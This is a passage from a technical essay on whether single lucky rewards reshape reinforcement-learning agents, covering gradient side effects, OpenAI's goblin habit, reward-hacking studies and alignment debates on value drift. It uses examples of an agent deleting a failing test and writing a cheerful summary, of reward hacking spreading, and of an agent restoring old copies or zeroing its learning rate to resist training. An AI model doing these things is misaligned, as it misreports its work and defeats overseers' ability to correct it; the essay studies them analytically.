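| Rare (1%) | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Usual (99%) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So a rare success counts at most twice as much as a common one. The change is larger for rare failures, which almost disappear from the update.

Osband tested the rule on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network guessed a digit and was told only whether the guess was right. The rule closed about half the gap between the ordinary policy gradient and a network trained on the correct labels. In a second task, a small transformer had to reverse a sequence of tokens. The rule beat REINFORCE, PPO and another method that weights samples by advantage alone, and its lead grew as the sequences got longer and correct answers became rarer. It also matched or beat the best alternative on most of 28 simulated control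 tasks.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains part of this success. When a policy is concentrated on a mediocre action, even worse actions lower the average reward, which gives the mediocre action a positive advantage and reinforces it. If the rule ignores actions with negative advantages, the mediocre action loses this support. On the earlier three-action problem with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary gradient took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best action. From the same start, the new rule moved directly toward the best action and left the second-best one much faster.

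Mei and Osband prove that the limiting form of the rule, which drops negative advantages, converges to the best policy when each situation has its own logits. They also construct a case with shared parameters in which the rule can converge to a suboptimal policy. The proofs use exact gradients, computed from every action's true average reward, so they don't cover flukes.

### Discoveries and flukes look the same

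The new rule corrects a fluke much more slowly than the ordinary update. In the running example, the first success raises the rare action's probability to 1.21%, almost as much as under the ordinary update. But a later failure with an advantage of −1 has a weight of only 0.012. By calculation, it takes about 91 failures, spread over some 8,300 draws, to bring the probability back to 1%, compared with one failure and 82 draws under the ordinary update.

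Noisy rewards can even reverse the direction of learning. The action that earns 1 in 45% of trials and −1 in the rest loses reward on average, and the ordinary update lowers its probability on average. The new rule gives almost full weight to the successes and hardly any to the failures, so on average it raises the action's probability until it reaches about 82%.

*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) describes the same weakness with a slot machine. One action always pays $1, while the other pays $50 once in a hundred trials and nothing otherwise, for an average of $0.50. When the second action pays $50, the reward is high and the action is rare, so the weight is close to 1. In an experiment on MNIST, Osband added random noise to the reward whenever the network guessed the digit 0. The new rule did better than the ordinary gradient while the noise was small, but collapsed once the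 noise had a standard deviation of about 1, the same size as the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. The ordinary gradient got worse only gradually. When the noise affected all the digits equally, the two methods declined together.

A test with corrupted rewards gave a more favorable result. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) used the reversal task again, but replaced the reward of a random 1% of episodes with a coin flip. The new rule had substantially lower error than every alternative. In another test, only perfect sequences earned a positive reward, and the program inserted a correct solution into one episode in a thousand. Only the new rule made meaningful progress at that rate, while PPO needed about ten times as many correct solutions.

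The two sets of results are compatible because the false rewards were distributed differently. In the corruption test they fell on episodes at random, so they seldom favored the same wrong sequence twice, while in the MNIST test they repeatedly favored one action. The MNIST pattern is closer to a grader that keeps making the same mistake, and Osband names verifier errors and reward hacking among the causes of "false delight", the rule's main failure mode. The suggested safeguards are to clip advantages, cap the surprisal and correct for probability ratios where reliable ones exist. The discrete-action experiments used small networks, with about 100,000 parameters in the reversal task, and Osband leaves open whether the gains carry over to large models.

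No weighting formula that uses only an action's probability and reward can distinguish a discovery from a fluke. If both have a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, the formula must give them the same weight. Osband states this limit and concludes that telling them apart requires either several trials or a learned model of the reward.

A few repeat trials can be enough to tell a good action from a fluke. Suppose one in a hundred rare actions is good and always earns a reward of 1, while the other 99 earn that reward in a tenth of their trials. After one success, the chance that the action is good is only 9%. After two it is 50%, and after three it is 91%. An agent that waits for its own policy to repeat the action needs about 150 more draws on average to get those two extra trials, while a training program that deliberately repeats the action needs only two. If the error lies in the grader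 and recurs every time, repetition doesn't help, and only a separate check of the result can expose it.

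## Does reinforcing one episode change behaviour in other situations?

Most of the calculations so far give each action its own logit in a single situation. If a chess program stored separate logits for every position, reinforcing a lucky pawn sacrifice would make that sacrifice more likely only in the position where it was played. One such update could not produce a disposition, because a disposition covers many situations.

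A neural network uses the same parameters to compute the logits for every position, so an update that makes a pawn sacrifice more likely in one position also changes the probabilities in positions the program has never seen. The program acquires a general tendency to sacrifice pawns only if these changes are large enough and mostly make sacrifices more likely.

### The overlap of two gradients

A short calculation gives the size of a side effect. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the rewarded response, and g′ the gradient of the log-probability of some other response in another situation. The update moves the parameters by ηA × g, where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. For a small step, the other response then changes by:

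change in its log-probability = ηA × (g · g′)

The dot product g · g′ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Nguyen and colleagues derive this formula for language models and treat the dot product as the model's own measure of how similar two responses are. If it is positive, reinforcing one response makes the other more likely. If it is negative, the other becomes less likely, and if it is zero, nothing happens to first order. A higher reward enlarges all the side effects by the same factor without changing which situations the update affects. (The formula assumes a plain gradient step. With Adam, some parameters count for more in the overlap than others.)

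When the two responses are the same, the overlap is the squared length of the gradient. In the running example this is 2 × 0.99², or about 1.96, which produced the rare action's 22% relative gain.

To extend the example to several situations, suppose the network describes each situation by a list of features, and each action's logit is a weighted sum of them. Let s be the similarity of two situations' feature lists, from 1 for identical lists to −1 for opposite ones. One success narrows the gap between the two logits by 0.198 in the rewarded situation and by 0.198 × s in any other. The table gives the results.

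| Situation | Similarity s | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewarded one | 1 | 1% | 1.22% |
| Related, same habit | 0.5 | 1% | 1.10% |
| Related, evenly balanced | 0.5 | 50% | 52.5% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Opposed | −0.5 | 50% | 47.5% |

The largest change in percentage points occurs in the related, evenly balanced situation, where the probability rises by 2.5 points, more than ten times the gain of the action that earned the reward. A rare action that happens to earn high reward could therefore have its most visible effect in situations where the agent was already undecided. Even there, one update of this size changes only about one choice in forty.

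### One reward for everything in the episode

The same reward multiplies the gradient of every token in an episode, so even steps that didn't cause the success can affect behaviour in other situations. Suppose a coding agent reads the instructions, deletes a test that its program fails, and writes a cheerful summary, and the grader passes the work. Only the deletion caused the success, but each step resembles different things the agent does in other situations. Reinforcing the deletion may make other shortcuts more likely, and reinforcing the summary may make other summaries more cheerful.

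Parts of an episode that had no effect on the result can even gain more probability than the part that did. Suppose a model opens half its answers with one phrase and half with another, and the choice doesn't affect the result. In a GRPO group of eight, the only success uses the running example's rare action and opens with the first phrase. By calculation, the update raises the rare action from 1% to 1.07%. If the failures use both phrases about equally, it raises the first phrase from 50% to 50.8%, about twelve times as many percentage points.

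Repeated successes separate the push on the rare action from the accidental push on the opening phrase. The next success is equally likely to open with the second phrase, which would push the phrase's probability back. Over n successes, the accidental pushes typically add up in proportion to √n, while the pushes on the rare action add up in proportion to n, as long as the probabilities haven't changed much. After a single success, nothing has yet cancelled the accidental push.

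### Large gradients and their side effects

If one lucky episode changed a language model's behaviour broadly, the rare tokens in that episode would be the most likely cause, because their gradients are by far the largest (409% of the full gradient's norm in one measurement).

Yang and colleagues, who found that the length of a token's gradient grows roughly with 1 − P, where P is the token's probability, also tested how these gradients affect other tokens. They took ten batches from their logic-puzzle training and applied the updates from different groups of tokens separately. When only tokens with a probability below 25% contributed, the probabilities of tokens above 75% changed more than when only those common tokens contributed. In the ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the common tokens with a positive advantage became more likely, so the updates from other tokens had largely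 overridden the effect of their own rewards.

This is direct evidence that updates spill over within a batch, but it concerns the combined gradient of many tokens. A large gradient moves the parameters far, but its effect on another situation also depends on how much it overlaps with that situation's gradient. Even if the logits there shift, the agent's choice rarely changes when one action is already much more likely than the others.

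A single success also has limited influence on the direction of the whole update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, the source of the 409% figure, compares the gradients from responses with positive and negative advantages. They were similar in length, at 122% and 92% of the full gradient. The gradient from negative advantages was closer to the full gradient in direction, with an average angle of 28° between their main directions of change, compared with 40.5° for positive advantages. Rare tokens also don't always dominate. They did when the program made two updates per batch of responses, but with sixteen, clipping removed so many of them that common tokens dominated.

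Nguyen and colleagues measured the side effects of each update on questions outside its batch. They had the original model write four responses to each training question, then recorded how each update changed the log-probabilities of those responses. The side effects grew as training went on, and they increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions. The model's average accuracy on test problems rose, but after about 300 steps it solved fewer problems than the original model when both had 256 attempts at each. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of correct solutions went with larger drops in the number of problems solved within 128 attempts.

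Some of this loss doesn't require interference between questions. A model that comes to favor one correct solution must give its other solutions to the same question less probability, and the measurement counts that as a loss too. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) tested for interference more directly, by comparing the gradient directions of correct and incorrect responses in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It found little conflict, either within a question or across the whole batch. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one tracks changes in probability over a training run and the other compares gradient directions, but it remains unclear how much of the lost variety comes from one question's updates harming another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that one update can raise the success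 rate on some prompts and lower it on others, depending on how similar their gradients are, so a general answer is unlikely.

### How many preferred actions change after one update?

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a single update changes behaviour across situations in two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, that learned to play Atari games. One update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, though each DoubleDQN update used only 32 recorded moments of play. Schaul and colleagues also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations. Their median guess was 1,000 updates, compared with a measured value of about one.

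The churn seems to come from the network's shared layers. Freezing every layer except the last reduced it sharply, while keeping the training data fixed had little effect.

These agents are value-based and don't use a policy gradient. Their networks estimate how much reward each action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If two estimates are almost equal, a tiny update can switch the agent from one action to the other. In the earlier table, a small update to an evenly balanced softmax policy raises an action's probability only from 50% to 52.5%. The percentages for Atari agents therefore show that one update affects behaviour in many situations, but they overstate how much a policy-gradient agent's behaviour would change.

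Most of the changes also did not last. Even after the agents' performance had levelled off, each update changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations. Schaul and colleagues estimate that an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average situation. A disposition would have to persist through these changes.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the most probable next token of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after 460 steps of GRPO training. The most probable token differed at only about 4% of positions. The researchers then generated text with the original model but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever the two differed. The table shows average accuracy on 120 competition problems.

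| Who chooses the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original model, with its own top token at disagreements after "Alright" | 14.7% |
| Original model, with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Changing a few choices can redirect a whole response. The substitutions nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, although the original model still wrote 96% of the tokens.

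It can be hard to tell whether a choice contributed to success or merely accompanied it. The trained model habitually began with "Alright", while the original model used almost as many different openings as it wrote responses. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain from training, so the word itself was useful, even though it looks like a verbal habit that was reinforced only because it appeared in successful answers. Small shifts in the probability of such openings could matter more than their size suggests, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much any single update contributed to these shifts.

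### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented example of a rewarded style spreading beyond the situation that earned the reward. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

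ChatGPT then offered several personalities, one of which, "Nerdy", was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a non-Nerdy response.

OpenAI had used a reward during reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. Its staff used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures. The comparison can't show whether the words themselves raised the scores or tended to appear in responses that were more playful in other ways. Either way, the update would have made the words more likely.

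The program applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose in samples without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. One would expect this if the gradients with and without the instructions overlapped almost completely. In the running example, a similarity of 1 would give a 1% action and a 0.01% action the same 22% relative gain. OpenAI also concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

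A second mechanism may have spread the habit further. Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, in which they train a model on example responses, some of which come from earlier models. If a rewarded style contains a verbal habit, the habit appears in more responses, and some of those responses become training examples. The next model then learns the habit from them, even without the original reward. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

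OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored the creatures and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The case shows that a reward in one narrow condition can change a model's style in general, and that the change can outlast the reward. It doesn't show that one event can do this, because the reward favored creature words across most of the datasets and so must have reinforced them many times. Copied training data also reinforced them. OpenAI doesn't say how many rewarded responses it took for the habit to become noticeable.

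### Training on a single prompt

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to about 74%, roughly the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Training on a single geometry problem instead raised the model's score on ARC-Easy, a test of non-mathematical reasoning, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

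But training on one problem involves many episodes. At every step the model wrote 1,024 responses to the problem, and the program made 8 gradient updates. With the algebra problem, the best MATH500 score came at step 1,860, after about 15,000 updates and 1.9 million responses. The fastest case was a number theory problem whose best score, 64.0%, came at step 20, after 160 updates and about 20,000 responses.

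Reward also explains only part of the gain. The original model often failed to present a final answer properly, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on some problems to fixing the format. A bonus for randomness, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score to 63.4%, almost as high as the best score from the number theory problem.

One of their tests is similar to repeatedly rewarding a fluke. They trained on the algebra problem several times, rewarding a different answer each time. The exact answer is about 12.7, but the dataset lists 12.8, which the original model produced in only 6.3% of its attempts.

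| Rewarded answer | Did the model learn to give it? | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (dataset's answer) | yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more precise) | yes | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong) | yes | 57.0% |
| 929725 (arbitrary) | no | 64.4% |

The model that learned to answer "4" did worse on other problems than the one that never learned its assigned answer, so reinforcing a wrong answer thousands of times in one situation did some general harm. That model still scored well above its original 36.0%. These are the best scores from each run on one small model, so differences of a point or two mean little.

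*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports similar transfer from one carefully chosen mathematics problem to physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked even better. The "one" in the title again refers to the number of problems, and these problems were chosen or designed to have broad effects. Reinforcing a rare action that happened to earn high reward wouldn't ordinarily have such effects.

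### Tracing the influence of early luck

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) followed a rare behaviour, reward hacking, across 325 training runs. In each run, a Qwen model with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters was trained to solve programming problems. The tests contained loopholes, so the model could hack the reward by earning it without solving the problem. The runs averaged roughly 230 updates and 59,000 responses.

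Hacking could start out rare and then take over quickly. Deng and colleagues recorded the step at which hacks made up at least half the responses in a run. That step varied considerably between runs with the same starting model and settings, and a model that hacked more often at the start didn't necessarily reach it sooner. Chance in the early draws is a plausible reason, as in the running example.

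They also built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct solution, a hack, or something else for each programming problem. It draws simulated responses and adjusts the probabilities, and responses to one problem can also shift the probabilities for others. After learning these adjustments from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the typical takeover step for eight new training recipes on the larger model with an error of 11.3%. Estimating the step from five real runs of each recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because five runs are too few to average out chance differences. The simulator's accuracy is consistent with hacks on one problem making hacks on others more likely, but it doesn't show how much that effect contributes.

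None of these studies isolates the effect of a single lucky episode, and a search found no experiment that does so in a large model. Researchers could update two copies of a model on the same batch, with one rare response earning a high reward in only one copy, and then compare the copies on unrelated prompts. Counting how often each copy shows a behaviour would require too many responses. If the rewarded response were one of 512 in the batch, and another behaviour with a probability of 1% got the full side effect, that behaviour's probability would rise by about 0.04% of its current value. By calculation, detecting this difference would take about ten billion responses from each copy. Comparing the log-probabilities that the two copies assign to the same fixed responses, as Nguyen and colleagues did with successive versions of one model, would avoid that sampling noise. To find out whether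 the difference lasts, researchers would have to continue training both copies several times with different random draws, since two runs soon diverge by chance alone.

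## Can an agent's existing values withstand one rewarded departure from them?

The calculations of side effects leave out the agent's influence on its own training. An agent's settled tendencies affect what it tries next, and what it has learned about an action's consequences can affect whether it repeats the action. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, think this influence can protect an agent from being changed by a single rewarded departure from those tendencies. They have argued this mostly in essays and online discussions, with very little experimental evidence.

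### Shards and value drift

The starting point is shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions ("shards") that reinforcement creates and particular contexts activate. For example, if you tell a joke and your friend's smile feels rewarding, the thoughts that led you to tell it become more likely in similar company. After many such events, you come to value the friendship.

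Turner applies the idea to artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever produced that behaviour, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. They don't automatically make the robot want the button pressed, because thoughts about the button played no part in the rewarded decisions. The essay originally stated that policy gradients reinforce the computations that came before the reward. Turner later withdrew this as not true in general and replaced it with the narrower claim that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A 2023 note limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't learn to predict the consequences of actions.

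Turner defines value drift as a substantial change, caused by reinforcement, in the relative influence of the shards that are active in everyday situations. His first example is cocaine, whose very large reward creates a strong tendency that is active in an unusually wide range of situations. In his second example, drift happens more slowly. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. Many small rewards have taught her to care about pleasing him, so she finds respectable reasons to attend his church and eventually converts. No single event changed her, and her values at each step influenced which experience came next.

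### Avoiding the experience altogether

If an agent's values influence which experiences it has, they can keep it away from experiences that would change those values. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. Its trainers put it in front of a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can predict that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. With on-policy learning, the agent is then never updated on the reward of 100.

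One critic in the online discussion replied that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the reward of 100, and would therefore seek it. The critic gave the example of EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its environment. The disagreement is about how the agent ranks its plans. A planner that ranks them by predicted reward takes the blueberry, but one that ranks them by a learned liking for raspberries can make the same predictions and still reject that plan.

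Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks that if completing the task and receiving reward coincide in the early examples, an agent may come to want one, the other or both, and that it is hard to predict which. An agent that mostly wants to complete the task might avoid situations where the two no longer coincide, as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs. He doesn't find this reassuring, because an agent could protect bad values in the same way.

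Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that incomplete exploration would teach an agent to value the task rather than the reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice. Another participant pointed out that small mismatches may be everywhere. A model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like, so it can't avoid these mismatches the way it could avoid a single maze.

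The avoidance also has to be nearly complete. Suppose the agent still enters the maze in one episode out of 10,000, and each episode gets its own update with the running example's learning rate. The blueberry's advantage of 99 would raise the probability of entering from 0.01% to over 99.99% after a single visit. GRPO would give the blueberry no more weight than any other lone success, so a similar increase would take several visits. But a softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so a long enough training run will usually include some visits.

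### The ketamine argument

Peli Grietzer, a writer and researcher, offers an argument for an agent that does try the action. It concerns a student who cares a great deal about mathematics, studies it every evening, and knows little about drugs. Someone recommends ketamine. The argument runs as follows:

1. The student takes ketamine before studying and has a good time, so reinforcement makes him more likely to do it again.
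2. He also learns that ketamine ruined the study session.
3. One reinforcement creates only a weak tendency, while his concern for studying is already strong.
4. That concern works through prediction, by turning him against plans that he expects to spoil his studying.
5. He therefore ends up less inclined to take ketamine before studying than he was before he tried it, even though the act itself was reinforced.

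Grietzer concludes that an agent can explore fairly freely without much risk of value drift, and needn't reason about its own values to do so. A reply to his argument makes the more general point that when an agent has predictive representations, such as a model of the world or a learned estimate of future reward, changes in its predictions can "outpace" reinforcement by altering the inputs the reinforced tendency depends on.

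Grietzer also proposed an experiment in which an agent learns to play a game that rewards it for jumping high. The researchers then add items that raise or lower its jumping ability, so that it learns to care about them. Finally, they introduce green potions, which reduce jumping ability but multiply the reward enough that the agent earns more overall. Grietzer tentatively predicts that the agent will try green potions and then avoid them, though he says the result might depend on which takes effect faster, the reinforcement or the learned association with poor jumping. A variant adds red potions, which improve jumping but reduce the reward. He expects training to eventually stop the agent from using them, and wonders whether an agent that encountered red potions first would learn to represent reward itself and respond differently to the green ones.

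Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment. An ordinary policy-gradient agent would probably learn to drink green potions if it kept sampling them, because they raise its reward. The more informative measurement would be the probability of drinking a second potion right after the first, in agents with and without a predictive model.

### How strong must the older value be?

Suppose the rare action in the running example is taking ketamine, with a reward of 1. The first trial raises its probability from 1% to 1.22%. Suppose the agent also learns that the action harms something it values, and that this lowers the action's logit by an amount we'll call the aversion. The table shows the calculated results if the action continues to earn a reward of 1 and the aversion doesn't change.

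| Aversion (logit units) | Odds divided by | Probability after the first trial | Average further draws to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.22% | 490 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.17% | 3,400 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.008% | 67,000 |

The argument holds easily for a single event. Reinforcement closes the logit gap by only about 0.2, so any aversion larger than that leaves the action less likely than before the trial. Offsetting a much larger update would take a much larger aversion. With an unnormalized advantage of about 23, the first trial would raise the action's probability to 50%, and an aversion of 2 would lower it only to about 12%.

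If the trials continue, however, a fixed aversion to the rewarded act only delays its takeover. A moderate aversion multiplies the delay by about seven, and a strong one might outlast the training run. Grietzer says reinforcement is gradual, and his conclusion depends on the agent seldom repeating the act. The goblin habit at OpenAI spread after training had rewarded it many times.

The table also assumes that the reward leaves the aversion alone, which is unlikely if one network computes both. Write the rare action's logit as:

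logit = habit − weight × predicted harm

Here the weight measures how much the agent's choices depend on the harm. A rewarded trial changes the parameters to make the action more likely, so it strengthens the habit and lowers the weight in proportion to the predicted harm. In Grietzer's story, the student predicts no harm the first time he takes the drug, so the first reward strengthens the habit but doesn't weaken his concern for studying. From the second trial on, he takes the drug despite expecting harm, and each reward makes that expectation affect his choices less.

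With a predicted harm of 1 and a starting weight of 2, as in the table's middle row, each further success lowers the weight by about 0.1. By calculation, the action's probability then passes 50% after about 2,400 further draws instead of 3,400. By that point, 25 rewarded repeats have reduced the weight to roughly zero. The agent still predicts the harm, but its choices no longer depend on it, which is value drift in Turner's sense.

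Ordinary success at studying can rebuild the weight, but slowly. If the agent already studies 99% of the time, a rewarded study session raises the corresponding logit by only about 0.001, compared with 0.099 for a rewarded departure. But the agent studies about 99 times as often as it departs, so the two effects roughly balance when both actions earn the same advantage. If the departure earns more, it becomes more likely over time.

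The argument also works only if the agent can learn an action's consequences separately from its reward. People learn from what they see as well as from what feels good, but a plain REINFORCE agent learns only from reward. If it takes the drug, earns a high reward and fails at its mathematics, nothing in the update teaches it to predict the failure. PPO's critic predicts only reward, so it would learn that the situation is worth more than it had estimated. Grietzer's mechanism is therefore most likely to be missing in the model-free setting, to which Turner restricted his essay.

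Pretrained language models are an intermediate case. Their training data describes ketamine, so they can predict its effects without trying it, and this makes them less likely to sample the action of taking it. But if a model does sample that action while predicting harm, even the first reward weakens the prediction's influence. Predicting the harm also helps only if the prediction affects which action the policy chooses. A model may describe the harm accurately when asked and still choose the rewarded action.

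Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is a deliberately speculative story about training an AI to value diamonds. The agent keeps learning to predict its observations throughout reinforcement learning, so it can discover consequences that the reward doesn't reflect. Turner thinks an occasional mistaken reward would do little damage, because it would only weakly reinforce some irrelevant habit, such as turning around near a wall. He expects the intended value to weaken smoothly as such mistakes become more common.

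Later in the story, the agent understands its training well enough to resist it. It restores an earlier copy of itself after an unwanted change, or sets the learning rate to zero before a harmful update. These defences require write access to the training program, which a predictive model alone does not provide. They would also block its developers' corrections as effectively as they block updates caused by flukes.

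### Training programs that force exploration

The discussion so far assumes that the agent decides what to try. Critics object that developers build reinforcement-learning algorithms to explore enough to find high rewards, even if the current policy doesn't favor the actions that earn them. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower form of Turner's claims but points out that the people who design the algorithms aim for reward. If an agent's caution makes it miss a large reward, these designers have a reason to change the algorithm.

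Turner argues that real agents can't explore everything. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume the agent keeps trying every action, but a robot that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. As he puts it, "Your learning algorithm doesn't force you to try drugs." *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* gives an example in which eating pizza earns 10 and wireheading, or triggering the reward mechanism directly, earns 100. If the agent explores fully, policy gradients keep raising the probability of wireheading indefinitely. Turner considers that much exploration unlikely in practice. The two positions share the same update rule but differ on how often the agent samples the avoided action.

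Developers have two common ways to make it sample such actions more often. An entropy bonus adds this amount to the reward for each action:

bonus = weight × −log(probability of the action)

Bolland and colleagues classify it among the bonuses that encourage less likely actions. At a weight of 0.01, the bonus is 0.046 for the running example's rare action and 0.0001 for the usual one. The bonus depends only on an action's probability, so it favors a rare action whether that action is excellent, useless or contrary to the agent's learned values.

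This push is very weak when the agent has already made an action extremely unlikely, because the average update still contains the action's probability as a factor. If both actions earn the same reward, a bonus with a weight of 0.01 takes, by calculation, about 6,000 draws to raise an action's probability from 1% to 2%, but about 18 million draws to raise it from one in a million to two in a million.

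A larger bonus weight works faster but distorts the result. If the rare action earns 0.05 less than the usual one, its probability settles at about 0.7% with a weight of 0.01 and at 38% with a weight of 0.1. Bolland and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a simulated car that starts on one valley floor and can earn more by crossing a hill to a deeper one. Without a bonus, training can get stuck at a policy that never crosses the hill. Increasing the weight removes the inferior solutions from the training objective, but it also moves the policy that maximizes the objective away from the one that earns the most reward. A moderately weighted bonus for visiting a wide range of positions left a single solution that was also close to the best.

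They also describe bonuses for actions whose results an internal model predicts badly. Such a bonus would discourage avoidance much more directly. The agent would get extra reward for entering the blueberry maze because it had never been inside, and the bonus would shrink only as the agent became familiar with the maze.

The other method is exploration noise, which makes the agent act at random some of the time. If a program replaces the agent's choice with a random one in 1% of steps, and there are ten actions, each action has a probability of at least 0.1%, whatever the agent predicts about it. For continuous actions, such as the force a robot arm applies, many programs instead sample from a bell curve centred on the agent's preferred action. Microsoft's *Optimistic Actor Critic avoids the pitfalls of greedy exploration in reinforcement learning* points out that this samples both sides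 of the preferred action equally often, although one side usually contains actions that recent policies have already tried. This noise doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so it can bring back an action the agent has learned to avoid, but in practice only one close to its usual behaviour. An action at least five standard deviations to one side comes up about once in 3.5 million draws.

Noise of this kind is also unlikely to produce departures that take many steps. If the blueberry lies ten turns inside the maze and noise produces each necessary turn one time in a hundred, the agent would complete the route by accident once in 10²⁰ attempts. And the agent can change course after each accidental turn. But a coding agent needs only one short command to delete a failing test, so a values-based aversion to that command would be tested much more often.

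Exploration methods are also less capable than the objection implies. In the essay *free play*, the writer Gwern calls the many existing approaches "all bad, complicated, or specialized". He thinks a general ability to explore might eventually emerge in large models trained on hundreds of varied tasks, though at considerable cost. An agent with that ability would choose to seek out new experiences without added noise.

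One of Turner's critics raised a different version of the objection. He argued that training in a complicated environment would itself reinforce the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit would eventually lead the agent to whatever earns the most reward. Turner replied that the agent would learn from experience to try new things that don't threaten its current values. He thinks people find it unpleasant to notice that their values have changed for the worse, which discourages the kind of exploration that caused the change. That may explain why someone is curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime. Turner is unsure whether this carries over to AI, and his doubt is reasonable because a standard policy-gradient program gives no negative reward when an agent's values change.

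### Does the order of experiences matter?

The defence depends on the agent already having the older value, as Turner accepts. Asked what happens if an AI presses its own reward button early in training, he agrees that it would become more likely to press it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict the effects. He compares this to keeping cocaine away from a child who is too young to understand addiction. On his account, a rewarded event that can be harmless late in training can shape the agent's values if it happens early.

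Turner's diamond story also relies on early values persisting as the agent becomes more capable. If concern for diamonds already produces the rewarded behaviour, the update has little to improve, so it barely reinforces competing motives. The softmax rule has the same property on a small scale, since an action already at 99% probability gains very little from another success.

A commenter on the diamond story questions how far this goes in large networks. As networks grow, each update changes the parameters less, and the network's response to a change becomes closer to linear. In a perfectly linear system, the updates from a fixed set of data would add up to the same total in any order. The commenter also sees no reason for a single gradient step to favor the existing motive, because the step strengthens every part of the network that would have contributed to the rewarded result. However,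 the commenter notes that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which could restore the effect of order.

Turner cites experiments on image and text classifiers in which networks with different architectures learned the examples of a dataset in much the same order. He uses them to argue that small models can reveal how larger ones will develop. The results also suggest that what such a network learns first depends more on the data than on chance. However, the classifiers all learned from fixed datasets.

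In on-policy learning, the agent's choices determine the data, so the order of the data can matter even if the network is perfectly linear. The running example has no network, yet the actions it happens to sample early still affect how long the rare action takes to become dominant. Large networks may therefore reduce the order dependence that comes from the parameters without removing the dependence that comes from sampling.

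A direct test would reward the same departure in two copies of an agent, one that has already learned the value it violates and one that has not yet learned it. If both copies then received the same further training and ended up equally likely to repeat the act, learning the value first would have given no lasting protection.
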